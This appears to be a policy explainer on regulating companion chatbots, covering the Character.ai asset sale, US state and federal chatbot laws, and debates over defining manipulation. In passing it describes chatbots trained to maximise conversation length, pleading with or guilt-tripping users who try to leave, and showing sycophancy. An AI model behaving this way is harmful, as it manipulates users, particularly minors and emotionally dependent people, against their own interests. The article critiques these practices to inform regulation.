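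Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that no accounts of under-18s, or their data, will go to the buyer. The buyer will receive adults' chat histories. The attorneys general had also wanted to protect chats written by minors who have since turned 18, but the announcement doesn't mention these. The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

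### What the laws cover

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in 2025, and California followed with Senate Bill 243. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws that year, several of them modelled on California's. The table sorts the main provisions described by JCOTS:

| Law or bill | Status | Aimed at engagement | Aimed at disclosure, age or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
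| New York | Law | None | Reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts |
| California SB 243 | Law | Break reminders for minors every three hours | Suicide protocol, notice to minors that the chatbot isn't human, no sexual material for known minors |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed by the House | Break reminders for minors after three hours | Notice that the chatbot isn't human, crisis resources for minors |
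| GUARD Act (federal) | Introduced | None | Age checks, no AI companions for minors |
| Virginia HB 635 | Under study | No companions for minors that put "mirroring" the user before safety | Notices, suicide protocol, other limits for minors |
| Virginia SB 796 | Under study | Systems to identify emotional dependence and reduce its risks | Notices, crisis messages, reports of deaths and serious injuries |

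Most of these provisions don't regulate the chatbot's objective. None expressly forbids a company from training on the length of conversations, as Chai did. Some states' laws also limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors, which comes closer to regulating engagement. The rules for future platforms in Meta's settlement with the states exclude services that are mainly chatbots.

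A break reminder every three hours is a weak limit. If the clock restarts with each session, a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening will never see the reminder, despite using the chatbot for about 60 hours a month.

Virginia's SB 796 is more ambitious, and would let the state's attorney general seek up to $50,000 per violation for each day it continued. But emotional dependence is hard to detect. If 20 of every 1,000 users are dependent, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 18 dependent users and 49 others. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings would go to people who aren't dependent. The company would also have to analyse everybody's private conversations to find the dependent users.

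Laws aimed only at companion chatbots may miss most of the use they are meant to address. In a British survey of teenagers cited by JCOTS, ChatGPT was the most popular "companion". JCOTS therefore recommends covering all chatbots and regulating their features. It suggests break reminders every two hours for everyone, a summary of use after each session, and a ban on features that make leaving harder than staying. It also proposes a default version with limited sycophancy and no simulated empathy. Users who want practical help might lose little with this default, since Kirk and colleagues found cold chatbots about as helpful as warm ones.

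The US Federal Trade Commission is still gathering information. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots used as companions, limit the chatbots' effects on children, and warn users and parents about the risks. The orders are not findings of wrongdoing.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that manipulates someone into harming themselves, but probably not one that pleads with a user who is saying goodbye and delays them by a minute, because the harm would not be significant. Australia's online safety codes, which began to cover companion chatbots in March 2026, are mainly about keeping sexual and self-harm material away from children.

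### Adults, free speech and lonely users

Many adults want a warm chatbot and understand that it is a machine, so a ban on warmth would override a reasonable choice. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users' angry protests about the company's guardrails, usage limits and advertisements. JCOTS would restrict certain features by default and let adults turn them on. This respects their choice and could still have a large effect, because people often keep default settings, as Meta found when it hid like counts.

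The First Amendment may limit how far American states can regulate chatbots. It protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that courts had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence against some claims before the settlement. A usage summary seems fairly safe from this objection because it doesn't restrict what the chatbot says. A rule against expressing affection would probably be harder to defend.

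Limits could also take support away from people who have little else. A commenter in the online discussion *AI craziness mitigation efforts* argues that for some users, a chatbot may be the only relationship from which they could build others. A Common Sense Media survey offers some support for this. Nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with the chatbot in real life. These are teenagers' own accounts, and about a third of users had also felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The objection is strongest against age bans, which remove the help along with the harm. It is much weaker against a ban on chatbots begging users to stay, because a chatbot can comfort people without doing that.

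### What counts as manipulation?

The hardest problem for legislators is to write a definition that covers harmful designs but not useful ones. A follow-up question can needlessly prolong a conversation or help someone find information they didn't know to ask for. A rule against pleading or guilt wouldn't cover the teasers that kept people longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A broader rule against prolonging conversations might stop a chatbot from mentioning an error it had just noticed in the user's tax return.

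Terms such as "reasonable efforts" leave much of this to state attorneys general, who often have few resources and no technical agency to help them. Legislators could avoid some of the argument about wording by requiring a measurement. For example, they could require a company to give a random group of users a neutral reply whenever they said goodbye, and to publish how much longer other users stayed. The company would also have to ask people whether they were glad they had stayed.
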